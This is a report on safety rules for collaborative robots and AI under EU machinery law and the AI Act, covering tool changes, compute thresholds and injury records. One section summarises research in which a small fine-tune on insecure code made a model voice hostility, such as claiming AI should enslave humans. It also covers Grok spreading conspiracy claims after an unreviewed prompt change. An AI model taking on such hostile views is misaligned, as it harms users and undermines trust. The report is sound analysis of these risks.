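The old figure was 0.60, so the swing across the bench has to slow down by about an eighth. For a free hand the permitted speed barely changes, because the hand is so light that the robot's mass makes little difference. If the hand is trapped in the carton, however, the force rises with the square root of the robot's mass, so a descent at the same 0.20 metres per second produces about 21% more force. If the old gripper passed its test with a first peak of 250 newtons, the new one would reach about 300 and exceed the impact limit of 280.

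The shape of the gripper can matter more than its weight. Suppose the old gripper touched the hand with a flat face 14 millimetres square, an area of 1.96 square centimetres. A force of 140 newtons spread evenly over that face produces a pressure of 71 newtons per square centimetre. If the new gripper has a metal edge 25 millimetres long and 2 millimetres wide, the area is 0.5 square centimetres and the same force produces 280 newtons per square centimetre. The 2016 ISO specification allows 190 for clamping the back of the weaker hand, a limit the old gripper met easily and the new one exceeds by nearly half. To meet it, the integrator would have to keep the force to 95 newtons or less.

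Combining the force and pressure limits gives these permitted speeds, in metres per second:

| Contact | Old gripper, 2 kg | New gripper, 7 kg, same flat face | New gripper, 7 kg, narrow edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Hand, free to recoil | 1.36 | 1.34 | 0.91 |
| Hand trapped in the carton, clamping limit | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since a real edge doesn't press evenly and sinks deeper into flesh than a flat face does. But it shows that the edge adds more danger than the extra weight. Five extra kilograms lower the arm's speed limit for contact with the chest by 0.08 metres per second, and the edge lowers it by another 0.30.

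A longer gripper also reaches further. Kim and Kim (2020), in *A Design Methodology of Task Safety Scenario*, calculate the greatest length of the whole installation like this:

total length = arm + gripper + workpiece − overlap between gripper and workpiece

The arm is 130 centimetres long, the gripper is 15, and the box adds another 15 because 5 of its 20 centimetres sit inside the gripper, so the total reach is 160 centimetres. A gripper twice as long increases the reach to 175. The integrator used the shorter reach to set the boundary that protects the worker's head. If the safety controller still has the old gripper's dimensions, the new gripper can come 15 centimetres closer to the worker before the arm stops.

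### When a changed machine counts as a new one

The robot standards require a risk assessment of the application, so a firm that fits a new gripper must redo the assessment and repeat the measurements for every contact the gripper affects. The firm does not necessarily have to repeat the legal formalities as well, because that is a separate question.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines the kind of change that makes a machine legally new, which its predecessor, the Machinery Directive, doesn't. It calls such a change a substantial modification. The change can be physical or digital, so either a new tool or a new program may count. It must come after the machine's sale or first use, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also affect safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. Finally, it must require either new guards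 or protective devices that in turn require changes to the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The catering gripper easily meets every condition except the last, which depends on the technician's remedy. The technician might round off the edge, add a pad and enter a lower speed. None of these is a new guard or protective device, so on a literal reading the modification is not substantial. If the technician instead installs a laser scanner that stops the arm when a hand comes near, and connects it to the safety controller, the modification probably is substantial.

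This result is odd, because the gripper is equally dangerous in both cases but only the more elaborate remedy requires paperwork. A firm might choose the simpler remedy just to avoid the paperwork. The rule does have some logic, because work on the safety controller can disable protection that used to function, so a fresh assessment is especially valuable there.

The European Commission first proposed a broader test. Under the 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, the test was whether an unforeseen change affected the machine's compliance with the essential safety requirements. The sharp edge would surely have counted. Under the final version, factories don't need a new declaration for many small changes, but the sharp edge is covered only by the employer's general duty to provide safe equipment.

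Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. In the packing cell, that would be the employer, who would have to sign a new declaration of conformity. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), from the Dutch industry association FME, warns members that a breach is an economic offence, punishable by a large fine and in exceptional cases by prison. The exemption for private individuals who modify a machine for their own use, which Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* calls strange, doesn't cover a factory.

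According to recital 26 of the European Union's Regulation, the modifier doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documents for unaffected machines in an assembly, so the conveyor's existing documents remain valid. Repairs and maintenance don't count as substantial modifications, as long as the machine still complies.

The factory shouldn't assume that the gripper's supplier or anyone else has assessed it together with this arm. The Regulation covers "interchangeable equipment", meaning devices that an operator attaches to a machine to change its function or give it a new one, but the definition excludes tools. The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "tool", but a gripper is arguably one.

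### Assessing several tools at once

Many firms buy a cobot because they can change what it does. In early 2018 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that arms from Universal Robots were popular with manufacturers that make many products in small batches. About 180 companies were taking part in a programme to develop software, sensors, grippers and other add-ons for the arms, and about 40 of these products were already on sale.

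Careful testing is hard to repeat when changes are frequent. Kirschner and colleagues timed the tests for three contact points and two body parts at 5.2 hours. A factory that changed its gripper every week and repeated the tests each time would spend about 270 hours a year on them.

The legal definition covers only changes that the manufacturer has not foreseen or planned, so a change it has planned for falls outside the definition. For software, recital 32 of the Regulation says that the risk assessment should address the updates the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. An integrator can do the same for tools by assessing a range of them before it signs.

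For the packing cell, the range might include any gripper and load with a combined weight of up to 7 kilograms, a total length of up to 175 centimetres and no contact face smaller than 1.2 square centimetres. The minimum face size comes from the chest's pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre, which a smaller face would exceed at an impact force of 280 newtons. The integrator would test the worst combination the range allows, then set the speed for it. A technician could then swap one permitted gripper for another after a short check of weight, length and edges.

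The drawback is that the arm would have to carry light boxes as slowly as heavy ones. To avoid this, an integrator can test each gripper separately and store safety settings for each. Testing three grippers would take 15.6 hours, but would only have to be done once. The controller then needs a reliable way to recognise the gripper, such as a coded plug. If the operator has to choose from a menu, one wrong choice could run the heavy gripper at the light one's speed.

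Workers also change how they work, and a plug can't detect those changes. Kim and Kim describe a job that requires gloves to stop parts from slipping. A worker with sweaty hands may use a towel instead, and another may keep taking the gloves off. They recommend writing one scenario for normal work and another that includes mistakes. In one of their scenarios, a worker distracted by a phone call switches off the robot's monitoring at the wrong moment, and a colleague walks in and inhales harmful fumes. The remedy is an alarm that sounds whenever someone switches the monitoring off outside the planned time. A firm can plan for such mistakes only if the integrator asks the people who do the job.

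### South Korea's certified workplaces

Planning in advance relies on the factory to notice when a change falls outside the range. South Korea added external checks. Its rules used to require a barrier around industrial robots, but ETNews reports that the government revised them in October 2017 to let cobots work beside people if they met safety standards.

*Development of Risk Assessment Method for Cobot Workplace and Regulation Response* (Jun, Ryu and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that followed. The manufacturer declared each model to the labour ministry and obtained a certificate for it under Part 1 of ISO 10218. The employer then needed a certificate from an independent body under Part 2, which covers the installed application. An inspection was due within three years of installation and every two years after that. *Improvement for the Safety on the Automobile-Parts Assembly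 Process using Collaborative Robot* (Cho, 2020) adds that the employer had to assess the contact between robot and person, the surroundings and the working method.

This went further than EU law, under which the integrator alone signs for most robot cells. It also proved hard to apply. Jun and colleagues point out that most cobot users would be small firms with little experience of risk assessment. Those firms had to show item by item that they complied with a standard from 2011, which predated the commercial use of cobots and described too few of their hazards. Kim and Kim list certification among the reasons cobots spread slowly in Korea, because the country lacked the experts, organisations and money for it.

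Jun and three colleagues proposed that employers declare their own compliance at installation, based on a complete risk assessment, and that inspectors check the documents later. They cited the EU and Japan as models. Two of the four worked at the state institute for promoting the robot industry, which also trained auditors for these workplaces. They knew the system well, but they also had a reason to want more robots sold. Their best argument is that firms may come to treat a mandatory certificate as a one-off formality. A certificate issued at installation doesn't cover a gripper added a year later, and a gripper fitted just after an inspection could be used for almost two years before the next scheduled inspection.

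In 2023 the city of Busan was still helping local firms obtain the certificates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Busan Company STS Robotech, Utilizing Korea's Largest Collaborative Robots, Obtains Safety Certification*. That year, robot companies complained to the Seoul Metropolitan Government that cobots serving drinks in cafés had to meet the same safety standards as those in factories. The government did ease the rules for cobots on moving bases. Asia Business Daily's *The Path to Commercialization of Mobile Collaborative Robots Opened* (2024) reports that a national safety standard for them took effect in November 2024. Until then, users had to fence off these cobots or give them a separate area.

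Japan leaves more of the safety judgment to the employer. Its Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare clarified in December 2013 that a robot of more than 80 watts needs no fence if the employer has assessed the risks, acted on the results and can conclude that contact no longer endangers workers. The employer must keep a record of the assessment.

Taiwan's approach seems better suited to changes. In *協同作業機器人作業安全評估要點*, Taiwan's Ministry of Labor requires employers to keep a safety assessment report and inspectors to compare it with what they find on site. Anyone who reads the report beside the machine should then notice an unrecorded gripper. In defining a "design change", the ministry names the robot's range of movement, its safety design and the reliability of its safety controls, but not the gripper, which is the part a factory is most likely to change.

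### The same question for an AI system

The AI Act also uses the term substantial modification but defines it differently. The term covers changes to a high-risk system, after sale or first use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. Such a change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose, even if it requires no new protective device. This test is close to the one the Commission first proposed for machinery. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, and a firm that substantially modifies someone else's system becomes its provider.

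The supermarket's tool for ranking job applicants has a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. If someone at the supermarket adds a line telling the tool to prefer candidates without gaps in their employment, it will disadvantage parents who took time off to raise children, most of whom are women. The change takes a minute and no training, but it could well affect the tool's compliance. If it does, and the software company had not planned for it, the supermarket will take on a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply.

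Like an integrator, the software company can plan for changes. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act explicitly states that changes aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The company could list the model versions it may switch to, the parts of the prompt that customers may edit, and the tests that each new combination must pass.

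A range of prompts is much harder to assess than a range of grippers. The integrator can identify the worst gripper because contact force rises with mass and pressure rises as the contact area shrinks. If the heaviest and sharpest combination passes, a lighter and blunter one should pass too. Prompts can't be ranked this way, because a short prompt isn't safer than a long one and two acceptable instructions may have a bad effect together. The software company therefore has to either test every new combination or keep the range narrow, for instance by letting customers fill in the job title and required qualifications but not write free text.

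### One third of the original training compute

The rules on substantial modification apply to high-risk AI systems. For the models inside them, the Act recognises that an existing model can be modified into a new one, but does not say when the modifier becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

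A modifier who doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, must use a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 if it doesn't.

| Original model | Training compute | Limit if the modifier knows this figure | Limit if the modifier doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
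| Without systemic risk | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the first model would therefore be its new provider if it didn't know the original figure, but not if it did. The fallback gives modifiers a good reason to ask the model provider for that figure, which the provider has no obvious reason to disclose.

A modifier who retrains all of a model's parameters works with the same number of them as the original provider, so by the rule of thumb for training compute, a third of the compute means about a third of the data. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because, with a fixed one, the same additional data could make a firm the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

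Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 operations. A modifier would have to train it on about 5.7 trillion more tokens to reach the limit. A publisher that trained it on an archive of 10 billion tokens (several billion words) would use about 6 × 10^21 operations, which is about 1/1,700 of the original compute and less than 1/500 of the limit.

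A firm that does cross the limit has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the firm must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models.

The limit doesn't apply to the original provider's own changes. A model remains the same model whatever the provider does to it after the main training run, even after release, and the provider must keep the documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess the risks continuously. For a company that updates its model every few weeks, this is better than the machinery rule because the company doesn't have to decide whether each update is big enough to count.

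It isn't always clear who modified a model. Many firms fine-tune models through an online service, while the models stay on the provider's computers. The guidelines require such cases to be assessed individually and suggest that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. If so, the provider might be responsible for changes its customers ordered.

### Small changes with large effects

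A large amount of additional training surely changes a model significantly, as the one-third rule assumes, but a tiny amount can too.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect didn't appear, even though an inspector who read only the code could not have told the two sets of training data apart.

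If each example had 500 tokens, the whole set would have 3 million. For the model with 100 billion parameters in the earlier calculation, the limit would be almost two million times that amount of training. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal the problem, so 20% is not the rate an ordinary user would see. But a company could accidentally cause the same problem by training a coding assistant on its own old, badly secured software.

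Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with other kinds of bad advice and in a model with only half a billion parameters. Training a single very small add-on to a model was enough. OpenAI researchers also reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored an affected model's behaviour. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, for better or worse.

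A new system prompt uses no training compute. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing its prompts. The ISO specification requires similar protection for a robot's safety settings. xAI's new checks did not prevent another problem in July, when Grok praised Hitler after an update that xAI again said was separate from the underlying model.

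New tools can matter even more, since they determine what a model's mistakes can affect. They are the closest counterpart to the new gripper on the old arm. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an unintended internet connection was enough to put real companies within reach. An office assistant that misreads an email does little harm while it can only write a summary. Once a deployer lets the same model make payments, the same misreading can cost money.

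### Why the Commission set the limit so high

The European Commission says it wants most developers to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden", and that the high threshold supports innovation. It expects few modifications to cross the threshold today, but more to do so as firms spend more on modifying models. Above the threshold, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change, so the modifier should take over.

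There are good reasons not to set a much lower limit. A rule that covered the publisher with its archive would also cover thousands of other firms, most of whose modifications are harmless. It would also do little for safety, because the duties for a model without systemic risk are mostly documentation, and documenting 6,000 examples of code would not have revealed that the model had become hostile. A lower limit would still miss changes to prompts and tools, which no compute limit can capture.

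Under the guidelines, the criterion is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and exceeding the one-third compute threshold is only an indication of such a change. The Commission could therefore argue that a small fine-tune that removes a powerful model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk. However, its summary for companies describes the one-third rule as if it were the criterion. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until someone brings a case, a firm far below the threshold will probably assume that it has no provider's duties.

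If the original provider can't foresee the risks of modifications above the limit, as the Commission reasons, then it should be expected to foresee many of the risks of those below it, though the guidelines don't spell this out. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can reduce these risks by checking customers' training data and testing each modified model before the customer uses it. A provider that lets people download a model can't watch what they do with it, so before release it should test how easily a small fine-tune removes the safeguards.

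The provider can't foresee every prompt and tool in the same way. For changes to these, a rule based on the kind of change would work better than one based on compute. A firm would have to repeat the relevant tests whenever it changed a model's instructions or safeguards, or gave it access to new tools or data. The AI Act's test of compliance and intended purpose comes close to this for high-risk systems, but the Act has no such rule for an ordinary office assistant. The burden need not be heavy, because a company that has automated its tests can often repeat them overnight, without the 5.2 hours someone would have to spend beside a robot.

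## Learned safety functions in machinery and the 2026 change to the AI Act

Suppose the tea company wants its packing arm to move faster when nobody is nearby. It could mount a camera above the bench and use software trained on pictures of people to slow the arm as a worker approaches and stop it if the worker gets too close. Unlike a light curtain, which reacts to anything that blocks its beams, a trained detector can tell a carton from a person, so it interrupts the work less often. But the worker's safety then depends on an AI system, and EU legislators have dealt with such systems in both machinery law and the AI Act.

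Few cobots use learned safety functions yet. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) write in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that industrial cobots typically rely only on predefined safety rules. The case still matters for AI regulation because legislators had to fit AI into robot safety law, and they changed their approach in 2026.

### A detector without a failure rate

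Performance levels cover hardware faults, but a trained detector can miss a worker crouching in dark overalls even when its hardware is working. A self-test finds nothing wrong because the error comes from the detector's training.

A firm could still demand the same dependability. Protective stops normally need level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If someone approaches the arm 20 times an hour, the detector may then miss at most one approach in 20 million. A statistical rule of thumb gives the number of tests, all without a miss, that would show this with 95% confidence:

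test approaches needed ≈ 3 / permitted miss rate

That comes to 60 million approaches, or about 340 years in front of one camera. A hundred cameras could collect them in three and a half years, but the developer would have to start again after retraining the detector. The result would also hold only for people and conditions like those in the test, so approaches by workers in blue overalls would be weak evidence about a visitor in a white coat.

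Detecting a person late can be as dangerous as missing them. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, if the detector needs an extra 0.2 seconds to recognise someone half hidden by boxes, the protective distance has to grow from 89 to 141 centimetres.

A second camera with the same software adds little protection, since both miss the same people. A laser scanner makes a better second channel because it only measures distances, so it fails for different reasons.

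ISO and the IEC addressed the problem in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. The report divides AI into three groups: AI that developers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, such as a conventional function that supervises it, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. A model trained to detect people probably belongs in the second group at best. ISO and the IEC plan to turn this guidance into requirements in a further document, TS 22440.

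In the packing cell, a supervised design would let the camera slow the arm early, while a scanner stops it at the protective distance whatever the camera reports. The integrator would have to calculate that distance for the arm's full speed, which takes up space and loses some of the camera's benefit, but workers' safety would not depend on the camera.

### What "self-evolving" covers

According to the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess only six categories of product. Four are hardware, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two cover safety functions "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the outside body assesses only that system, and the manufacturer assesses the rest of the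 machine.

The European Commission can put a product on this compulsory list if it presents a serious potential risk and, for example, no harmonised standard covers it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Learned safety functions meet both of those conditions. This system is a good way to decide who needs outside checks, because the Commission can move a category to a less strict list once reliable standards exist.

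The Regulation also requires the controls of self-evolving machines to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct it at all times. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the firm must keep the data for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

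But the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and specialists disagree about whether it covers a detector that stopped learning before it left the factory, as most do. At a webinar by the European standards body CEN, a participant argued that the term means further learning during operation and that other AI therefore faces no special requirements. CEN (2024) replied that the name matters less than whether anyone can predict how the system will react, and that the question arises only for safety functions.

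Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broadest view, counting nearly every trained model, including those with fixed parameters. It argues that the unpredictability comes from training, whenever that took place. Intertek also sells AI assurance services, so a broad definition would bring it customers. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If they are separate, a trained detector with fixed parameters uses machine learning but is not self-evolving.

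The narrower reading fits the wording better, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning" if every trained model evolved by itself. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) also describes machines that can learn to perform new actions, which a fixed detector can't do. Yet Intertek is right about the danger, because nobody can list in advance the images a fixed detector will misread, even though it gives the same answer to the same image every time.

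The disagreement matters more for some products than for others, because the Regulation has a second, less strict list. This list includes all protective devices that detect people, with or without AI. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow a harmonised standard that covers the relevant requirements.

| Detector with fixed parameters | If it counts as self-evolving | If it doesn't |
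|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Outside assessment | Outside assessment, unless the maker follows a suitable harmonised standard |
| Built by a firm into its own machine | Outside assessment of the detector | Probably assessment by the firm alone |

A firm that sells person detectors would probably need an outside body either way for now, because it would struggle to find a harmonised standard that covers learned detection. The definition matters most to an integrator that trains its own detector and builds it into a robot cell.

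It also affects how the AI Act treats that detector. AI in a product is high-risk under the Act only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product law calls for outside assessment. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies, reproduces a UK government memorandum on this point. Products on either list can qualify, even if the manufacturer may avoid outside assessment by following standards, but products on neither list can't. The narrow reading could therefore exempt the integrator's home-made detector from both outside assessment and the high-risk rules, even though its failure would hurt a worker just as badly.

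### How machinery left the high-risk rules

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, most of them don't, and the EU has to write corresponding requirements into the product law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

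The machinery amendment was a late addition to the Omnibus and was not in the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025. The Commission published its analysis with that original version and made no separate impact assessment. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the amendment as presented at short notice and contentious for a long time. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal expected in late April 2026.

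Some accounts date the change to May, when negotiators agreed on it. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

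Little of the AI Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery beyond the rule for classifying AI as high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and the Act's final provisions. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by legislators. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

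The European Union also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient doesn't qualify. In the packing cell, the definition would cover the camera that detects people but not one that checks whether the tea labels are straight.

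### Duplicate rules or missing rules

In the UK government's talks with businesses, which included two roundtables in Belfast, machinery firms complained mainly about the complexity of complying with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act for the same machine. The Department for the Economy reports that industry welcomed the Omnibus because firms could rely on machinery legislation alone. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

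That benefit is smaller than it sounds, because the AI Act already requires manufacturers of Section A products to use the assessment procedure in the product law and include the AI requirements in it. Other articles let a firm combine the risk management required by the two laws, and likewise the quality management. A machine builder would have had more to check and document, but not necessarily two complete assessments.

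The industry's case for one coherent set of rules is stronger, because the two laws define important terms differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is a product sold separately, whereas under the AI Act it may be any part of a machine. Their definitions of substantial modification also differ, so an integrator that changed a detector might have to reassess the machine under one law but not the other. A machine builder with ten employees could reasonably want a single definition of each term. The transfer doesn't fully provide that, because the AI Act still determines which machines contain high-risk AI.

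The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026) put its case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, using the example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

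They argue that the Omnibus removed clear duties before anyone had written the replacements, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry the old duties over. They also point out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. In their view, the change followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

Their claim that machinery law has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is too broad. If the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation requires the record that is missing from their example. But that record exists only to prove compliance to a national authority, which must give reasons for requesting it. The example still reveals a weakness, because the driver and the safety representative have no right to see the record.

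The Omnibus that moved machinery out of Section A also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Machine builders would therefore have had no such duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The postponement caused the extra year's wait, so the dates don't quite support Ståhl and Romani's description of the period until August 2028 as a gap that the transfer created.

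The transfer to Section B creates a different danger, because the duties for machinery now depend on the Commission finishing its work. Under Section A, they would have applied automatically on 2 August 2028. If the Commission misses that date, high-risk AI in medical devices will be subject to the new duties and high-risk AI in machinery won't.

The unions are also right that standards can't fill such a gap. Until there are AI standards specific to machinery, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. But the Commission hasn't written most of those requirements yet, and most of the AI Act's standards are unfinished. Until the requirements exist, a manufacturer that ignores a standard breaks no AI-specific duty, unless the existing rules on self-evolving machines apply.

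The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present. This weakens both sides' more dramatic claims, because the AI Act would not have burdened most machine builders soon and few workers now depend on the detectors in question. The choice will matter more if learned detectors become common, so the contents of the delegated act deserve more attention than the dispute over the transfer.

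### No draft yet

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the delegated act by early December 2026. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission also plans a separate request for standards on machinery with AI. Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend that period to four months. An act adopted after early April 2028 could therefore miss the deadline. Manufacturers would need to know the requirements well before the deadline to design a detector.

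Progress on the official guide to the Machinery Regulation is not encouraging. The guide's editorial group had a 41-member subgroup working on AI safety functions and software, and its three drafting teams were due to deliver texts by 12 January 2026 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts on AI in October. In November, the Commission's machinery experts endorsed chapters on subjects such as seat belts, vibration and cybersecurity.

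When the Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027, manufacturers may have to decide whether their detectors are "self-evolving" before official guidance explains the term. The guidance won't be binding, but a small firm with no lawyers would probably follow it.

### Where sector rules help, and where they don't

Machinery law is a sensible place to regulate person detectors. Specialists in machinery safety know how fast people walk, how long a robot arm takes to stop and what happens to a hand under a gripper. If a detector fails, the harm is bodily injury, which machinery law is already designed to prevent, and one firm takes responsibility for the finished machine.

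Rules written for AI cover problems that machine builders have less experience with. The European Union names bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address. Bias can make a robot less safe. For example, a detector trained mainly on standing adults may overlook someone in a wheelchair. Tests of force and stopping distance would not reveal this if every tester could walk. The AI Act's requirements on training data are therefore among the most important for the Commission to carry over in full.

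The Omnibus has a better rule for products that remain in Section A. The Commission may lift a duty in the AI Act only where the product law already protects people at least as well. For machinery, the Omnibus removed the duties first and promised equivalents later. Applying the Section A condition to machinery would have given machine builders most of what they wanted without making workers' protection depend on a deadline.

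Legislators can't move the rules for a general-purpose AI model into a sector's law in this way. The same model might watch the packing cell through a camera, rank applicants for the supermarket and answer a nurse's questions about drug doses. Legislators would have to copy the model provider's duties into machinery law, employment law and medical law, and keep the copies consistent. None of these laws would cover someone who uses the model at home to plan a holiday, or the model's skill at breaking into computers, which belongs to no product sector.

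Machinery law would also be hard to apply to the company that made the model. If an integrator used a general-purpose model to detect people, the integrator would be responsible for the finished cell. The model would hardly count as a safety component, because its provider didn't design or intend it for a safety function. This makes sense for the cell, but machinery law would not require anyone to test the model for defects that could affect many other products.

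The Omnibus keeps supervision of general-purpose models separate from supervision of the machinery that uses them. The Commission's AI Office already supervises the models. It gained exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that a model provider or a company in the same group builds on its own model, but not for systems in products covered by Annex I. The AI Office would therefore supervise the model behind a robot's detector, while national machinery authorities would supervise the robot cell. If a model update made the detectors worse, each national authority might see a few unexplained incidents, but only the AI Office could demand answers from the model provider about the update.

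However, the connection between the levels became weaker. Article 25, which requires written agreements with suppliers, no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to carry it over. An integrator whose detector keeps a robot from crushing someone will have to negotiate for such an agreement, while the software company with the recruitment tool will have a legal claim to one. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26 either, so the employer's duty to report risks to the provider may also disappear.

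The delegated act can't easily fix this because the Commission has to put the new requirements in an annex about how to design and build machines. That annex is poorly suited to duties on a distant model provider or on the employer who uses the machine. The Commission could at least require the machine builder to obtain enough information about the model to test the detector properly, and to choose another supplier if the provider refuses.

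## What injury records and integrators' experience show

The cobot rules are worth borrowing only if they keep workers safe and leave the robots useful enough for factories to buy. American records of deaths involving robots go back to 1992, long before factories used many cobots. Most evidence on cobots themselves comes from companies' accounts, in which they complain more about slow robots and limited guidance than about injuries.

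### Deaths, amputations and broken legs

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years, fewer than two a year. Carr (2023), in *Robotics research in other industries*, reports that stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths, and that in 32 cases the robot struck the worker. In 24 cases someone was maintaining the robot, and a fence doesn't protect a technician who has to go behind it to do that work.

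*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) covers injuries that people survived, using reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Employers must report any injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* has the largest of the three counts, from South Korea.

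| Study | Place and period | Cases | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 with stationary robots |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with 93 injuries | 54 accidents with stationary robots, 23 with mobile ones |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents that injured operators | 355 in manufacturing, 14 elsewhere |

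These divisions do not separate cobots from fenced robots, but the dates help a little. South Korea did not allow cobots to work beside people without a barrier until October 2017, so most of the Korean period came before that change.

The totals also depend on what the researchers count as a robot accident. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at the federal institute for workplace safety had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015. Layne's later count covers two more years but is a third lower. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a public list of cases that match the keyword "robot", includes a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also an employee who died of natural causes. Someone therefore has to read every case to decide whether it counts as a robot accident.

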